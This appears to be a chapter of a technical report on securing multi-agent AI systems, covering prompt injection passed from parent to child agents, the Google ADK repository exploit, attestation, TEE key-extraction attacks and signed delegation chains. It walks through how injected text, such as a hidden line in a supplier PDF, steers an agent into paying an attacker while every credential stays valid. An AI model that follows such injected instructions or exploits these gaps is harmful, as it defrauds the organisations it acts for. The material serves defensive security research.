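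Xakep's *Исследователи вынудили ИИ-агента Google атаковать собственный репозиторий* (2026) also describes an earlier attack by the same researchers. It began with two pull requests (proposed code changes). One mixed a genuine fix with malicious code, and the other contained a prompt injection. A low-privilege agent read the injection and posted a command that started a more powerful agent. The attacker could then forge a record showing that a person had requested a review and that Google's Gemini had approved the code. A human maintainer still had to merge the malicious change.

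Lisichkin's disclosure places the exploit in Google's own repository, and The Hacker News specifies that the flaw was in the repository's automation, not in the package that developers download. Some retellings are misleading about this. PointGuard AI's *Google ADK Lets Low-Trust Agents Influence Privileged Automation* describes a weakness in agents built with the kit and points readers to the kit's list of software releases. It also dates the fix to July, but Google's patch deleting the three workflows is dated 9 June.

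Lisichkin calls this the first practical case of one agent exploiting another in a real production system. However, the attackers were researchers, and they found no sign that anyone else had used the flaw or tampered with a release of the kit.

A rule that limits child agents to their parents' permissions would not have stopped this attack, because the repair agent inherited nothing from the analysis agent and already had greater permissions of its own. GitHub correctly verified that adk-bot had posted the command, but this check could not show whether anyone responsible for the project wanted the repair. Pillar recommends giving each bot its own account and narrower permissions, and requiring an approval that untrusted text cannot generate.

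### What the 58–90% figure measured

The 58 to 90 percent success rate that The Decoder reports for the "sub-agent spawning trap" probably comes from Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*. They attack systems in which one agent, the orchestrator, assigns work to several others. The user asks for something harmless, and one of the agents opens a web page or file that the attacker has prepared. The text in that page or file manipulates the information the agents use to coordinate, so the orchestrator directs them to do what the attacker wants.

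The figure appears to be the share of attempts in which malicious web content made such a system run the attacker's code, with the range reflecting different orchestrators. That is serious, but an orchestrator can run the code through an agent that was already part of the system. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how often a parent would start a new child with a poisoned prompt, as the purchasing agent might after reading the hidden-instruction PDF.

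The study is still relevant to what passes between agents. Its attacks worked where earlier ones had failed against the same models and software. Cai and colleagues also cite Lupinacci and colleagues (2025), who found that models always complied with malicious requests from other agents, even models that resisted the same requests in an ordinary injection. A child agent may therefore follow an instruction from its parent that it would refuse if the same instruction appeared in an invoice.

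### Three proposed remedies

Cai and colleagues propose role-limited memory, a registry of capabilities and a revocation log. They explain how each would have stopped the attacks they tested on OpenClaw, but do not report implementing any of them.

With role-limited memory, the runtime divides the parent's memory into segments and gives each a sensitivity label, such as "public", "task-local" or "privileged". A child receives only the segments that its role entitles it to read:

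*m*(*b*) = {segments of *m*(*a*) whose label is within the clearance of ρ(*b*)}

In the joke experiment, the "popcorn" rule would count as local to the main agent's task, so the child would never receive it. Cai and colleagues leave accurate labelling of segments to future work. A deeper difficulty is that the labels describe how secret a text is, not how trustworthy it is. Text from a supplier's invoice is hardly secret, and if the runtime labels it "public", the hidden line could pass to every child. A separate label for the source of each segment, like those in CaMeL, would address this better.

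The capability registry is a list, kept outside the model, of what each child may do. When a parent starts a child, the registry records the tools and capabilities for the child's role, and nobody can change the entry afterwards. A parent cannot grant anything that it does not have itself. Software then checks every action against the list:

permit action *x* by child *b* only if *x* is in *b*'s entry

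The child that compares delivery notes would have tools for reading delivery notes and orders, and the software would refuse a payment whatever the child's context contained. This is the strongest of the three designs because it does not depend on the model's reasoning, but it works only if every action passes through the check. In the Bitcoin experiment, Cai and colleagues attribute the termination to the child's reasoning and do not identify a tool call. Reasoning alone cannot stop a process, so some part of the software must have carried out the order, and the registry would have to cover that route too.

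Because the entries are fixed, an attacker cannot expand a child's permissions by changing its prompt, but the company also cannot reduce them after it discovers an attack and would have to stop the child. When an agent tries to stop a sibling, the paper describes both refusing the request outright and referring it to their shared parent for approval. Referral gives little protection if the parent is compromised.

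The revocation log deals with stale copies. It is a shared list to which the parent can add entries but from which nobody can delete them. When the employee removes the white line at 10:05, the parent adds an entry that revokes that segment. Before the child uses an item *c* from its copied memory, it checks the log:

*c* is valid only if the log contains no revocation of *c*'s segment later than *t*₀

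If the child's model is responsible for this check, an attacker may persuade it to skip the check or ignore the result. Cai and colleagues therefore suggest a stronger version in which the runtime checks the log before carrying out an action. Even then, somebody first has to notice the poisoned text, and a revocation cannot undo a payment the child has already made. The child may also have restated the instruction in its own notes, and the design does not specify how revoking the original would affect those notes.

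All three remedies also let the parent's model decide the child's task. A compromised purchasing agent could start a child as an invoice payer, a role for which the registry would allow the payment tool, and tell it to pay the attacker's account. The child would have a clean memory and only the permissions its role requires. To stop the payment, someone other than the parent would have to limit what the child may be authorised to do, which is the purpose of signed delegation.

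## What does cryptographic attestation prove about an agent?

When the manufacturer's bank receives a payment order from the purchasing agent, it may want to know who operates the agent, which software the agent's machine loaded, who authorised the payment, and whether the order is exactly what the runtime sent. Each is a separate claim with its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence | Signer | Verifier | Main assumption |
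|---|---|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer operates this agent | A certificate linking a public key to a name, and proof that the runtime holds the private key | The manufacturer's identity server | Any service the agent contacts | The server issues the certificate only to the right process, and nobody has copied the key |
| The machine loaded this software | Hashes of the software, with a fresh random number | A key inside the processor | A service that knows the hashes of approved versions | The hardware keeps its key secret and reports the right hashes |
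| The finance department authorised this payment | A grant naming the agent, the permitted actions and an expiry time | The finance department, or a server acting for it | The bank | The signer had the right to authorise the payment and meant to do so |
| The runtime released exactly these bytes | A receipt containing a hash of the output | The runtime | Whoever receives the output | The runtime signs what it really sends, and nobody else has its key |

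Any of these claims can be true while another is false. For example, a thief who installs the approved software on a rented server can prove that the server loaded it, even though the manufacturer does not operate the server.

Authorisation usually takes the form of an access token. Otsuka and colleagues describe "on-behalf-of" tokens, for which the agent sends its own credential and the employee's token to an authorisation server. The server issues a new token that names the agent and the employee separately, so the bank can tell which of them is acting, which it couldn't do if the agent reused the employee's token. CIBA, another standard, lets the employee approve a request on their phone, which is useful because agents often act long after the employee has logged out. Both cover only the step from a person to an agent, so a chain of parent and child agents needs further signatures.

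### Issuing a short-lived identity

SPIFFE is an open standard for giving running programs names and certificates, and SPIRE is software that implements it. A SPIRE server issues the certificates, and a helper program on each machine hands them out. The project calls this helper an "agent", but it contains no AI. Following SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts*, the manufacturer's purchasing agent would get its certificate like this:

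1. An administrator registers the agent's runtime with the server. The entry contains a name and the properties a process must have to receive it, such as a particular user account or file path. SPIRE calls these properties selectors.
2. The helper starts and proves to the server which machine it is on. In Amazon's cloud, for example, it sends an identity document that Amazon has issued for that machine, and the server checks the document with Amazon.
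3. The server gives the helper a certificate of its own and the list of entries it may serve.
4. The helper generates keys for the registered programs, has the server sign a certificate for each, and stores the certificates.
5. The runtime requests its certificate over a connection that exists only inside the machine.
6. The helper gets the number of the calling process from the operating system and uses it to look up the process's properties.
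7. The helper compares these properties with the selectors and hands over the matching certificate.

The runtime never has to present a password. This avoids the common weakness of storing one secret to obtain others, since a thief may find the stored secret. The certificates can also be short-lived. In an example from KubeDojo's training course *Module 4.8*, they last one hour and the helper renews them automatically. A thief who copies the private key can then use it for an hour at most, unless they can get back in.

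Two programs with such certificates can open a connection on which each proves its identity to the other, but the proof covers only that connection. If a payment order passes through a gateway, the bank sees the gateway's certificate and not the agent's. Otsuka and colleagues describe a draft standard that closes this gap by adding a signature to every request, covering the request's address, its time and a random number. In April 2026 the draft's security section was still a placeholder reading "TODO Security", although the payments company Block already uses SPIFFE with related standards in production.

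A SPIFFE certificate shows that a process with the registered properties is running on a recognised machine. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* that it does not identify the model's weights or confirm how the agent behaves. It also may not distinguish a child agent from its parent, because SPIRE has no basis for giving them different names if they run in the same process or in processes with the same registered properties. To tell them apart, the manufacturer would have to run children under separate accounts or in separate containers, each with its own registration entry.

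SPIRE also depends on the operating system to report a process's properties accurately. An attacker who controls the operating system can make any program look like the purchasing agent.

### Proving which software a machine loaded

Remote attestation moves this trust from the operating system to the hardware. It often uses a trusted execution environment (TEE), a feature of some processors that encrypts a program's memory and is meant to shield the program even from the machine's owner. Intel's versions are SGX and TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

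*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), an Internet Engineering Task Force document known as RFC 9334, sets out common terms for remote attestation. The attester is the machine that provides evidence about itself. A verifier assesses the evidence, and a relying party uses the verifier's result to decide how far to trust the machine. For example, the manufacturer might run its purchasing agent on a cloud server and want the agent to receive its payment credential only if the server has loaded approved software.

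1. **Measurement.** As the server starts, each layer of software measures the next before starting it, typically by computing a hash. Code built into the hardware measures the program that loads the operating system, that program measures the operating system, and the operating system can measure the runtime. The result is a list of measurements *m*₁, …, *m_k*. No layer may alter the measurement of itself.
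2. **Fresh challenge.** The verifier sends the server a random number *n*, called a nonce, so that an attacker cannot answer with old evidence.
3. **Signed evidence.** The server signs the measurements and the nonce with a private key held in its hardware:

   *s* = Sign(*sk*, H(*m*₁, …, *m_k*, *n*))

4. **Comparison with reference values.** The processor's manufacturer has certified that the key belongs to genuine hardware. The verifier checks this certificate, the signature and the nonce, then compares every *m_i* with its list of approved values.
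5. **Release of a credential.** The verifier signs a result. The relying party, in this case the manufacturer's credential service, applies its own rules to the result and releases the payment credential.

RFC 9334 has a similar use case in which a device maker releases a machine-learning model, or the key to decrypt it, only to devices that pass attestation. Birkholz and colleagues also warn against granting access just because a device passes. For example, a company may want to admit only the healthy laptops it owns to its network, not every healthy laptop from a certain manufacturer. Likewise, anyone can load the approved runtime onto a genuine processor, so the credential service also needs to check whose server it is.

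The nonce proves that the server signed the evidence after the verifier sent the challenge, but not when it took the measurements, which may date from when it last started. The server's state can also change immediately after it signs. Timestamps could help, but many TEEs have no trustworthy clock of their own. The manufacturer can limit the damage by making the payment credential expire quickly and repeating the attestation before each renewal.

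### What a measurement can cover

The measurements do not have to stop at the runtime. A company can include any file that is complete when the agent starts.

| Part of the agent | Can a start-up measurement cover it? |
|---|---|
| Runtime | Yes, including its settings if the company adds them |
| Model weights | Yes, if the company runs the model itself; for a rented model, only the provider can measure them |
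| System prompt | Yes, if it is a fixed text |
| Tool list | Yes, but not the results the tools will return |
| Context | No, because the runtime assembles it later |
| Memory | Only its contents at that moment |

Attestation measures an agent's runtime, weights, prompt and tool list, but the agent's next output also depends on its context. If the purchasing agent reads the PDF with hidden instructions at 10:00, its context changes but the measured parts do not, so attestation at 9:59 and at 10:01 gives the same measurements and verdict. The measurements also stay the same if the agent saves the attacker's account number to its memory.

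The runtime could measure the context again after each step, but the verifier would have nothing to compare the result with, because nobody can know in advance the correct hash of a context that contains an invoice from this morning. Such hashes are more useful as a record. In a hash-chained log, each entry contains the hash of the previous entry, so an investigator with a trusted copy of the latest hash can detect a change to any earlier entry.

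Otsuka and colleagues describe SVIP, a method for rented models that uses a model's internal states to show that a particular model produced a given output. It could detect a provider substituting a cheaper model. It cannot detect a prompt injection, because the right model still produces the output.

### Receipts for released output

Liu and Yu (2026), in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, propose signed receipts for what an agent releases. They use the word deployer for the organisation's service that hosts an agent and controls its signing key. In their design, the runtime does the signing and the model is untrusted. When the purchasing agent's model has written a payment order *o*, the runtime computes its hash:

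*h* = SHA-256(*o*)

The runtime puts *h* into a record *r* that also contains the identity of the agent and the deployer, the times of creation and expiry, a reference to the parent agent, and a 128-bit random number. It then signs the record with the deployer's private key:

*s* = Sign(*sk_D*, H(*r*))

The bank looks up the deployer's public key in its own list and checks that nobody has revoked it. It then checks the signature and the expiry time, makes sure it has not seen the random number before, and computes the hash of the order it received. If someone has changed a digit of the account number on the way, this hash differs from *h* and the bank rejects the order.

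The model never has access to the key and does not fill in any part of the record. An attacker who steers the model can therefore change the payment order, but cannot make the receipt describe a different order from the one the runtime sent. This protection ends if the attacker controls the runtime or has stolen the key.

Receipts are mainly useful after an incident. If the agent has paid the false account, a valid receipt shows that the false number was already in the order when it left the runtime. The manufacturer can then stop looking for someone who altered the order in transit and examine what the agent had read.

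Receipts add little delay. Liu and Yu ran 30 tasks under each of three conditions, with a parent agent, a child agent, a tool and a small language model on one computer. A task took 771 milliseconds on average without receipts, 826 with basic receipts, and 813 with a version that also required the parent's signature. That version involves more work than basic receipts, so its lower average suggests that random variation was about as large as the delay the receipts added. The tests left out some of the delays of a real deployment, such as those from a separate key-management service.

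The researchers also gave their verifier 27,000 deliberately faulty sets of records, and it rejected them all. They present this as a test of their program and not as proof that nobody can defeat the design. Their prototype does not number the outputs within a session, so a bank could not tell from the receipts that two genuine orders had arrived out of sequence. Each verifier also keeps its own list of the random numbers it has seen, so a repeated receipt that one verifier rejects might pass at another that has not seen it.

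### Valid signatures on harmful actions

Suppose the bank checks all four claims, but the PDF with the hidden instruction has passed the sanitiser. The model follows the instruction and outputs an order to pay 9,900 euros to the attacker. The runtime has a genuine certificate. The processor signs the hashes of the approved software, because the PDF has not changed that software. The finance department's grant covers payments up to 10,000 euros, and the receipt matches the order byte for byte. All four claims are true, so the bank pays the attacker.

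Otsuka and colleagues argue that no current technique can prove why an agent acted. A trusted execution environment (TEE) runs a hijacked agent as faithfully as a sound one. A zero-knowledge proof, which proves a statement without revealing the data behind it, can show that an agent had the right to open a database even while the agent is stealing from it. They call it a "category error" to assume that correct cryptography implies correct meaning.

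Their other argument concerns what they call agent identity integrity. When an attacker uses text to take control of a verified agent in the middle of a task, the agent's credentials still identify it as the manufacturer's. The identity system cannot detect the change of control, so it continues to treat the agent as trusted. The researchers therefore regard valid credentials as necessary but not sufficient for trusting that an agent acts for its principal.

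Otsuka and colleagues base this on an analysis of existing technologies and report no experiment. An experiment is hardly necessary, because checking a message's signature doesn't involve checking why the message was sent. Liu and Yu accept the same limit for their receipts, which are not meant to show that an output is safe.

*The Aegis Protocol* (Adapala and Alugubelly, 2025) reports that none of 20,000 simulated attacks succeeded against a system combining agent identities, signatures and proofs of policy compliance. The simulation had 1,000 agents, and the attackers did not adapt. Half of the attacks tried to impersonate an agent and half tried to break a policy, so the result does not measure protection against a payment that complies with the policy but goes to the wrong account.

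Otsuka and colleagues suggest adding a check on the agent's behaviour, with the issuer revoking its credential if there are signs of hijacking. Existing standards let the issuer notify other services as soon as it decides to revoke. Deciding when to revoke is harder, because a payment to the false account looks like any other paid invoice. A monitor for unusual behaviour would also raise false alarms, and each one could cut off an agent that is working properly.

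### Copied credentials and unreliable registries

Some systems require the agent to sign every request with its key, so that a stolen access token is useless by itself. This does not help if the thief has also copied the key.

An attacker can also run many copies of an agent under one credential. For payments, the copies add little to the risk, since one agent can send a hundred orders almost as easily as a hundred agents can. A limit on the credential's total spending covers both cases. Copies are more dangerous when a check depends on the number of agents. If the manufacturer pays an invoice only when two of three agents approve it, an attacker who can pass off two copies of one agent as independent reviewers can get any invoice approved.

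A company can tie a credential to one particular trusted execution environment (TEE), so that a copy of the agent elsewhere cannot use it. Otsuka and colleagues say this makes cloning harder but doesn't prevent it, because an attacker can set up more TEEs on other machines.

Verifiers also need a reliable registry of which public key belongs to which operator. Liu and Yu assume somebody vets each deployer before adding it to this registry. They state that their design does not protect an open system in which attackers can register themselves. In such a system, an attacker could register a name close to that of a real supplier, sign false invoices with the matching key, and pass every check.

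Some designs deliberately have no registrar. In the Aegis Protocol, each agent generates its own identifier and publishes its public key through a network built on Bitcoin. Such an identifier can show that the manufacturer is dealing with the same key holder as last month, but not who that key holder is, which matters most when a new supplier gets in touch. Ramil and colleagues assume that attackers can register valid identifiers and copy models at almost no cost.

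The A2A protocol, which Google developed for communication between agents, has a similar weakness. An agent publishes an "Agent Card" that lists its name, skills and login requirements, and its operator may sign the card. The signature protects the card against later changes. But the operator writes the card, and Otsuka and colleagues note that no third party confirms which model the agent uses or how it behaves.

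Relying on a third party to vet an agent means trusting that party. Ramil and colleagues describe an attacker who compromises the issuer that vouches for the hash of an agent's model. The attacker can then swap the model and have the issuer certify the new hash, and every later check will succeed. As a remedy, they propose comparing the agent's measured behaviour with its registered profile, a check that does not depend on the issuer. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that behaviour can identify an agent, because the same model can respond differently to the same input. Averages over many tasks may be steadier than single responses, so the comparison might expose a model that is worse or different throughout. But a model that misdirects one invoice in a thousand would barely change the averages.

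Otsuka and colleagues expect that if a company uses a strict registry to block all unregistered agents, some employees will keep using theirs through channels the company does not log. They cite a survey in which organisations reported 82% confidence in their ability to govern agents but monitored or secured an average of only 47.1% of their agents.

### When the hardware gives up its key

Remote attestation depends on the processor keeping its signing key secret. In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech published TEE.fail, an attack that extracts these keys. SecurityWeek reports that the attacker needs physical access to the server, and according to The Hacker News (2025) the equipment costs less than $1,000. The researchers obtained keys from Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. In some cases, these included attestation keys from "fully updated machines in trusted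 status".

With an extracted attestation key, an attacker can sign the hashes of the manufacturer's approved runtime while running an altered one. The verifier receives correct measurements, a fresh nonce and a valid signature, so the credential service releases the payment credential. The researchers also used extracted keys to defeat Nvidia's protection for graphics processors. An operator could therefore claim to be running a customer's model in a protected environment while running it without protection.

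Two other physical attacks had become public a few weeks earlier. WireTap came from the same two universities, and Battering RAM from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham. Intel accepts that both can expose SGX attestation keys, but regards them as outside the protection its memory encryption offers. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), an announcement about the newer attack, does not change that position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also places physical attacks outside the scope of SEV-SNP and says that AMD plans no mitigations. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* takes the same position in response to a separate report.

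AMD does sometimes fix problems that it considers out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* concerns another attack that requires physical access, for which the company released updates in December 2025.

Intel and AMD had stated these limits in advance, but companies use TEEs largely so that they do not have to trust whoever runs a remote server. *TEE.fail* describes the promise to users as private data and correct computation on machines they do not control. The people who run those machines have physical access to them, or can give it to others.

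Tom's Hardware reports that a flaw called Fabricked would let a malicious cloud provider read the protected memory of AMD servers and forge attestation reports. This attack is harder to dismiss as out of scope because it uses start-up software that the provider controls, and AMD's own threat model already treats that software as untrusted.

If the manufacturer's verifier accepts any genuine processor of a certain type, a key extracted from one such processor anywhere in the world may be enough for an attacker to pass its check. Birkholz and colleagues describe a narrower arrangement, in which the verifier trusts only the keys of specific devices, such as those on the company's own premises. An attacker would then need a key from one of those devices. The manufacturer would have to maintain the list of trusted devices and guard the building, and it could no longer move the agent to any available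 cloud server.

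## Can signed delegation stop a compromised parent from creating rogue agents?

If a child of the purchasing agent sends the bank a payment order, a certificate can show that the manufacturer runs the child, but not who allowed it to pay. To check that, the bank needs a delegation chain, the sequence of authorisations from the principal through each parent to the acting agent. Signed delegation can stop an agent that has no such chain and prevent a child from holding more authority than its parent. A compromised parent that stays within its own authority is harder to stop, because the authorisations it signs for its children are all valid.

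### A delegation chain, field by field

Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, proposes a format called the Agent Identity Protocol, in which the whole chain is one token made up of blocks. The person or system that starts the task signs the first block. Each agent that delegates adds another block and signs it with its own key, which the runtime can hold so that the model never sees it. At the manufacturer, the chain for the child that compares delivery notes might look like this:

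| Field | First block | Second block |
|---|---|---|
| Signer | Finance department | Purchasing agent's runtime |
| Recipient | Purchasing agent | Child agent, identified by a new public key |
| Permitted actions | Read documents, pay invoices, start children | Read documents |
| Spending ceiling | 10,000 euros | 0 euros |
| Further delegations allowed | 1 | 0 |
| Expiry | 10:30 | 10:15 |
| Purpose | Process today's invoices | Compare delivery notes with orders |

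The child presents the token whenever it uses a service. *AgentCap* (2026), a similar design, has the verifier start with the newest block and work back to the first:

1. It checks the signature on the block.
2. It compares the block's permissions with those the parent held when it delegated.
3. It checks that nobody has revoked the block.
4. After repeating these checks for every block, it verifies the first block against the key of the service that grants authority.

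All the blocks have to be valid at the same moment, and the verifier may not rely on an earlier result.

Prakash's format leaves protection against copied tokens to the connection over which the token travels.

### Permissions that can only shrink

Scope attenuation is the rule that each delegation may keep or reduce permissions and never add any. If *S₀* is the set of permissions in the first block and *S_n* the set held by the last agent, then

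*S_n* ⊆ *S_(n−1)* ⊆ … ⊆ *S₀*

An agent also may not pass on a higher spending ceiling or a later expiry time than its own. However long the chain is, no agent in it can hold a permission that the finance department did not grant at the start.

Designs differ in how they handle a parent that requests too much authority for a child. *L3M* (2026) refuses the whole request. *Bounded Agents* (2026) instead has the surrounding software give the child only the permissions that the parent and the child's role share. The second approach interrupts less work, but a refusal is easier for an investigator to notice, and a request for excess authority may be the first sign that someone is steering the parent.

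The rule also assumes that software can determine which of two permissions is narrower. This is easy for amounts and lists of tools, but harder when deciding whether "edit supplier contacts" falls within "manage supplier correspondence". *Overlaying Governance* (2026) concludes that each field of work needs its own ordering of permissions. If the manufacturer treats all supplier details as one permission, a child agent that needs to correct a phone number could also change a bank account.

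Attenuation limits what a child agent can do itself, but the child can still influence its parent. Kolhe (2026), in *Control the Chain, Secure the System*, describes a demonstration by the security research team Unit 42 in which a financial assistant asked a malicious research agent for market news. The reply contained a hidden instruction, and the assistant bought ten shares without telling the user. Kolhe, who runs the agent security business at the identity company Okta, blames the research agent's inherited access to the assistant's trading tool. But in his account the assistant placed the order and was allowed to trade, so narrower permissions for the research agent would not have prevented the purchase.

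### OAuth, narrowing tokens and AgentKernel

OAuth is a widely used standard for giving software limited access to an account. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020) describes how a program can trade one token for another at an authorisation server. Like an on-behalf-of token, the new token can name both the employee and the agent, and it can also list earlier agents in the chain. But Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out that this list is only informational and that the standard does not define how to validate the chain. Their draft, *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, proposes six ways to do so.

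With OAuth, only the server can narrow a token, so a parent has to contact it for every child. Macaroons, an older token format, let the holder do this alone. The issuer computes a keyed hash, a hash that nobody can calculate without a secret key *k*. Each holder who adds a restriction *r_i* uses the previous hash as the key for the next one:

*t₀* = HMAC(*k*, token identifier)

*t_i* = HMAC(*t_(i−1)*, *r_i*)

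The holder passes on only the restrictions and the latest hash. The recipient can add another restriction but can't remove one, because that would require an earlier hash that it never received. A verifier recalculates the sequence from *k*, so every verifier needs the secret. Prakash notes that any verifier could then forge tokens.

Biscuit, another token format, avoids this by using public-key signatures, so the bank can check a token without being able to create one. Biscuit also has a small logic language for conditions, such as a limit on the amount or the time. According to Kolhe, no major identity provider supported macaroons or Biscuit natively in March 2026.

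The Agent Identity Protocol uses Biscuit for its longer chains. It adds ways to find an agent's public key, a limit on the number of delegations, and a purpose field that must not be empty. Prakash ran 100 attempts at each of six attacks, and the software rejected all 600. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six attacks, but not a delegation beyond the permitted depth or one with a blank purpose. The perfect score is limited evidence, because each attack broke a rule that the software was written to check, and repeating such an attempt 100 times adds little to trying it once.

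The protocol adds little overhead. Each delegation adds 340 to 380 bytes, and checking a chain of five takes less than a millisecond. In ten tasks with a parent, a child and a real language model, creating and checking the tokens took 2.35 milliseconds out of an average of 2.75 seconds.

Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernel*, go further and take the decision to start a child away from the parent. An ordinary program cannot create another process by itself and has to ask the core of the operating system, called the kernel. In AgentKernel, an agent similarly has to ask a separate trusted program, which handles the request as follows:

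1. It checks that the child's requested permissions are within the parent's signed maximum.
2. It checks that the tree of agents has not reached its maximum depth.
3. It issues a signed identity card for the child, which expires no later than the parent's.
4. If someone later revokes the parent's card, the cards of all its descendants become invalid too. This is called cascading revocation.

The kernel keeps the private keys, so neither the model nor the agent's application code can sign an authorisation. In one place the paper requires a child's permissions to be a strict subset of its parent's, but elsewhere it allows the two sets to be equal, which would let a parent give a child every permission it has.

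Zou and colleagues present a design but have not yet measured its speed or resistance to attack, and they have deferred the formal proofs. Their guarantees hold only if the agent cannot bypass the kernel, which a password left in a settings file could allow it to do. They also classify a poor decision that complies with policy as a reliability problem rather than a security violation, which excludes much of what an attacker can achieve by steering a parent's model.

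| Mechanism | Who creates the child's authority | Who can verify it | Main weakness for chains of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth token exchange | The authorisation server | Services that trust the server | The standard does not validate earlier steps |
| Macaroons | The parent | Anyone with the issuer's secret | Every verifier could forge tokens |
| Biscuit | The parent | Anyone with the public key | The format does not define agents' identities |
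| Agent Identity Protocol | The parent | Anyone who can find the public keys | The verifier keeps no running total of spending |
| AgentKernel | The kernel | Services that trust its registry | A route around the kernel defeats it |

The newer designs share a broad approach: they keep the whole chain and narrow permissions at each step. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cautions that this agreement comes from a few early sources and is not yet a consensus.

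### A false parent and a stolen child key

A chain can also cross from one company to another. Suppose the manufacturer's purchasing agent sometimes gives work to an agent at a logistics firm, and a thief steals that firm's signing key. The thief could try to sign a false record that the purchasing agent had ordered a job. Liu and Yu, whose signed output receipts also refer to a parent agent, compared three ways of recording that link.

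A linked list works like a hash-chained log. The child's deployer signs the child's record, which contains a hash of the parent's record. But the thief can hash any parent record they have seen, put the hash into a new child record and sign that with the stolen key, so the record doesn't show whether the parent agreed.

A Merkle chain replaces the parent's hash with one that covers all the ancestors. Software hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs until a single hash remains. Someone can then prove that a record belongs to the chain without showing all the others. This does not help against the thief, who can also calculate the hash.

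In the co-signed graph, both deployers have to approve the link. They sign the same text *τ*, which contains the hash of the parent's record and every field of the child's record except the signatures still to be added:

*σ* = (Sign(*sk_parent*, *τ*), Sign(*sk_child*, *τ*))

The thief can produce only the second signature, so the verifier rejects the claim. The table shows this and other cases.

| Stolen key | What the thief attempts | Linked list | Merkle chain | Co-signed graph |
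|---|---|---|---|---|
| The child's | Claim a parent that never agreed | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| The parent's | Change the parent's record after a child has referred to it | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| One deployer's | Rewrite later records from that same deployer | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Both the parent's and the child's | Invent a delegation between them | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

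In their timing test on one computer, Liu and Yu also submitted a false claim made with only the child's key. The linked list accepted it, but the co-signed graph rejected it. Tasks took an average of 813.1 milliseconds with the co-signed graph, 5.5% longer than the 770.8 milliseconds they took without any evidence. Most of the task time went to generating text.

In a separate test on three Amazon servers in different data-centre zones, all 1,000 valid chains passed. The verifier rejected a repeated record, an unregistered parent and a revoked child key. Neither test involved independent companies.

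The 27,000 faulty sets of records that their verifier rejected came from a fixed list of manipulations, such as removing a record from the middle of a chain or moving one in from another chain. They ran each manipulation 1,000 times per design. Zero acceptances in 1,000 runs gives a statistical upper limit of 0.38% on the acceptance rate, but only for further attempts of the same kind. A real attacker would look for a manipulation outside the list, so a stronger reason than this test to trust the co-signed graph is that the thief cannot forge the missing signature without the parent's key.

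This protection does little against a compromised parent inside one company. Liu and Yu require two signatures only when a delegation crosses from one deployer to another. The purchasing agent and its child agents have the same deployer, so one signature is enough. A thief with the manufacturer's key can rewrite that part of the chain in any of the three designs.

### When an honest runtime signs for a steered parent

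An agent that an attacker has set up on a rented server has no chain leading back to the finance department. If it sends the bank a payment order, the bank refuses it, however convincing the order looks. A child that the purchasing agent starts after reading the hidden-instruction PDF is different:

1. The model follows the white line and outputs a tool call for a child that can pay invoices.
2. The runtime, which the attacker does not control, checks the request. The purchasing agent may pay invoices and start children, and the requested ceiling is no higher than its own.
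3. The runtime creates a key pair for the child and signs the new block. The purpose field contains "Pay open invoices", which the model wrote.
4. The child orders a payment of 9,900 euros to the attacker.
5. The bank finds that every signature is valid, that no permission has grown and that nothing has expired. It pays.

Nobody has forged anything. The finance department allowed the purchasing agent to pay and delegate, and the runtime recorded the delegation correctly. Prakash explicitly says the protocol does not address misuse within the granted permissions. AgentKernel's checks on starting a child would also pass, because they compare the child's permissions with the parent's, not with what the employee wanted. Another part of AgentKernel might still stop the payment. If fixed rules flag a tool call as ambiguous or high-impact, a second language model judges whether the call fits the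 user's stated goal and may ask a person to confirm. But the rules might not flag a payment under the limit.

An attacker who controls the runtime can also skip any limit on child agents that the runtime itself enforces, and can sign a false purpose without involving the model. A separate kernel or authorisation server on another machine can still refuse requests, but it has to assess them knowing that everything the runtime sends, except its key, may be false.

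A thief who has copied both the purchasing agent's key and its current token can add blocks on any computer. If the format allows parents to delegate offline, nobody has to approve the new blocks. The thief cannot change the first block, because the finance department signed it, so the permitted actions, the depth limit and the 10:30 expiry still apply. After 10:30 the thief needs a new first block. If the thief has stolen the finance department's key instead, they can sign one themselves, and attenuation no longer sets any useful limit.

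### What can refuse the child

To limit a steered parent, someone has to decide in advance which child agents it may create, and software outside the model has to enforce that decision. The policy can restrict each child's role and purpose, the number of children and the depth of the agent tree.

The role is the easiest to restrict. *AgentCap* requires an explicit rule for every pair of agent types. The manufacturer could allow its purchasing agent to start document readers and write no rule for payers. The software would then refuse to create the child requested in the white line, even though the parent has the payment permission. Each rule also has a maximum depth, so the manufacturer could prevent document readers from starting children of their own.

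Limiting how many child agents a parent can start requires a counter, because a signature shows that one child is valid but not how many others the parent has started. Liu and Yu give each parent a signed maximum, and the verifier keeps a count of the children presented to it. If the manufacturer sets the limit at two children per invoice, an attacker cannot use one PDF invoice to start a hundred.

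*Bounded Agents* sets limits of this kind for a whole session before the agent begins. The limits include depth, irreversible actions, computing cost and the total damage the agents could do. The surrounding software tracks them, and the agents cannot negotiate higher ones.

A child agent's purpose is the hardest thing to check. The Agent Identity Protocol rejects an empty purpose field but accepts any text in it, and a steered model can write a plausible sentence. The manufacturer could compare the child's task with the employee's original request, which the runtime can save before the agent reads any supplier's document. A request to compare delivery notes would not justify a child that pays invoices. But if the employee asked the agent to "deal with today's invoices", almost any child might seem to fit. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes it as an open problem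 to specify a task precisely enough for software and clearly enough for users.

Refusing the child also leaves the parent's own permissions in place. The steered purchasing agent can still send the 9,900 euros itself, and an agent that reads the false-account PDF can pay that account without creating a child. A policy on children prevents an attacker from multiplying the agents and from keeping one running after the parent has stopped. Companies that want many payer agents to handle many invoices will have to permit that role and rely on limits on total spending.

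### Twenty children with 10,000 euros each

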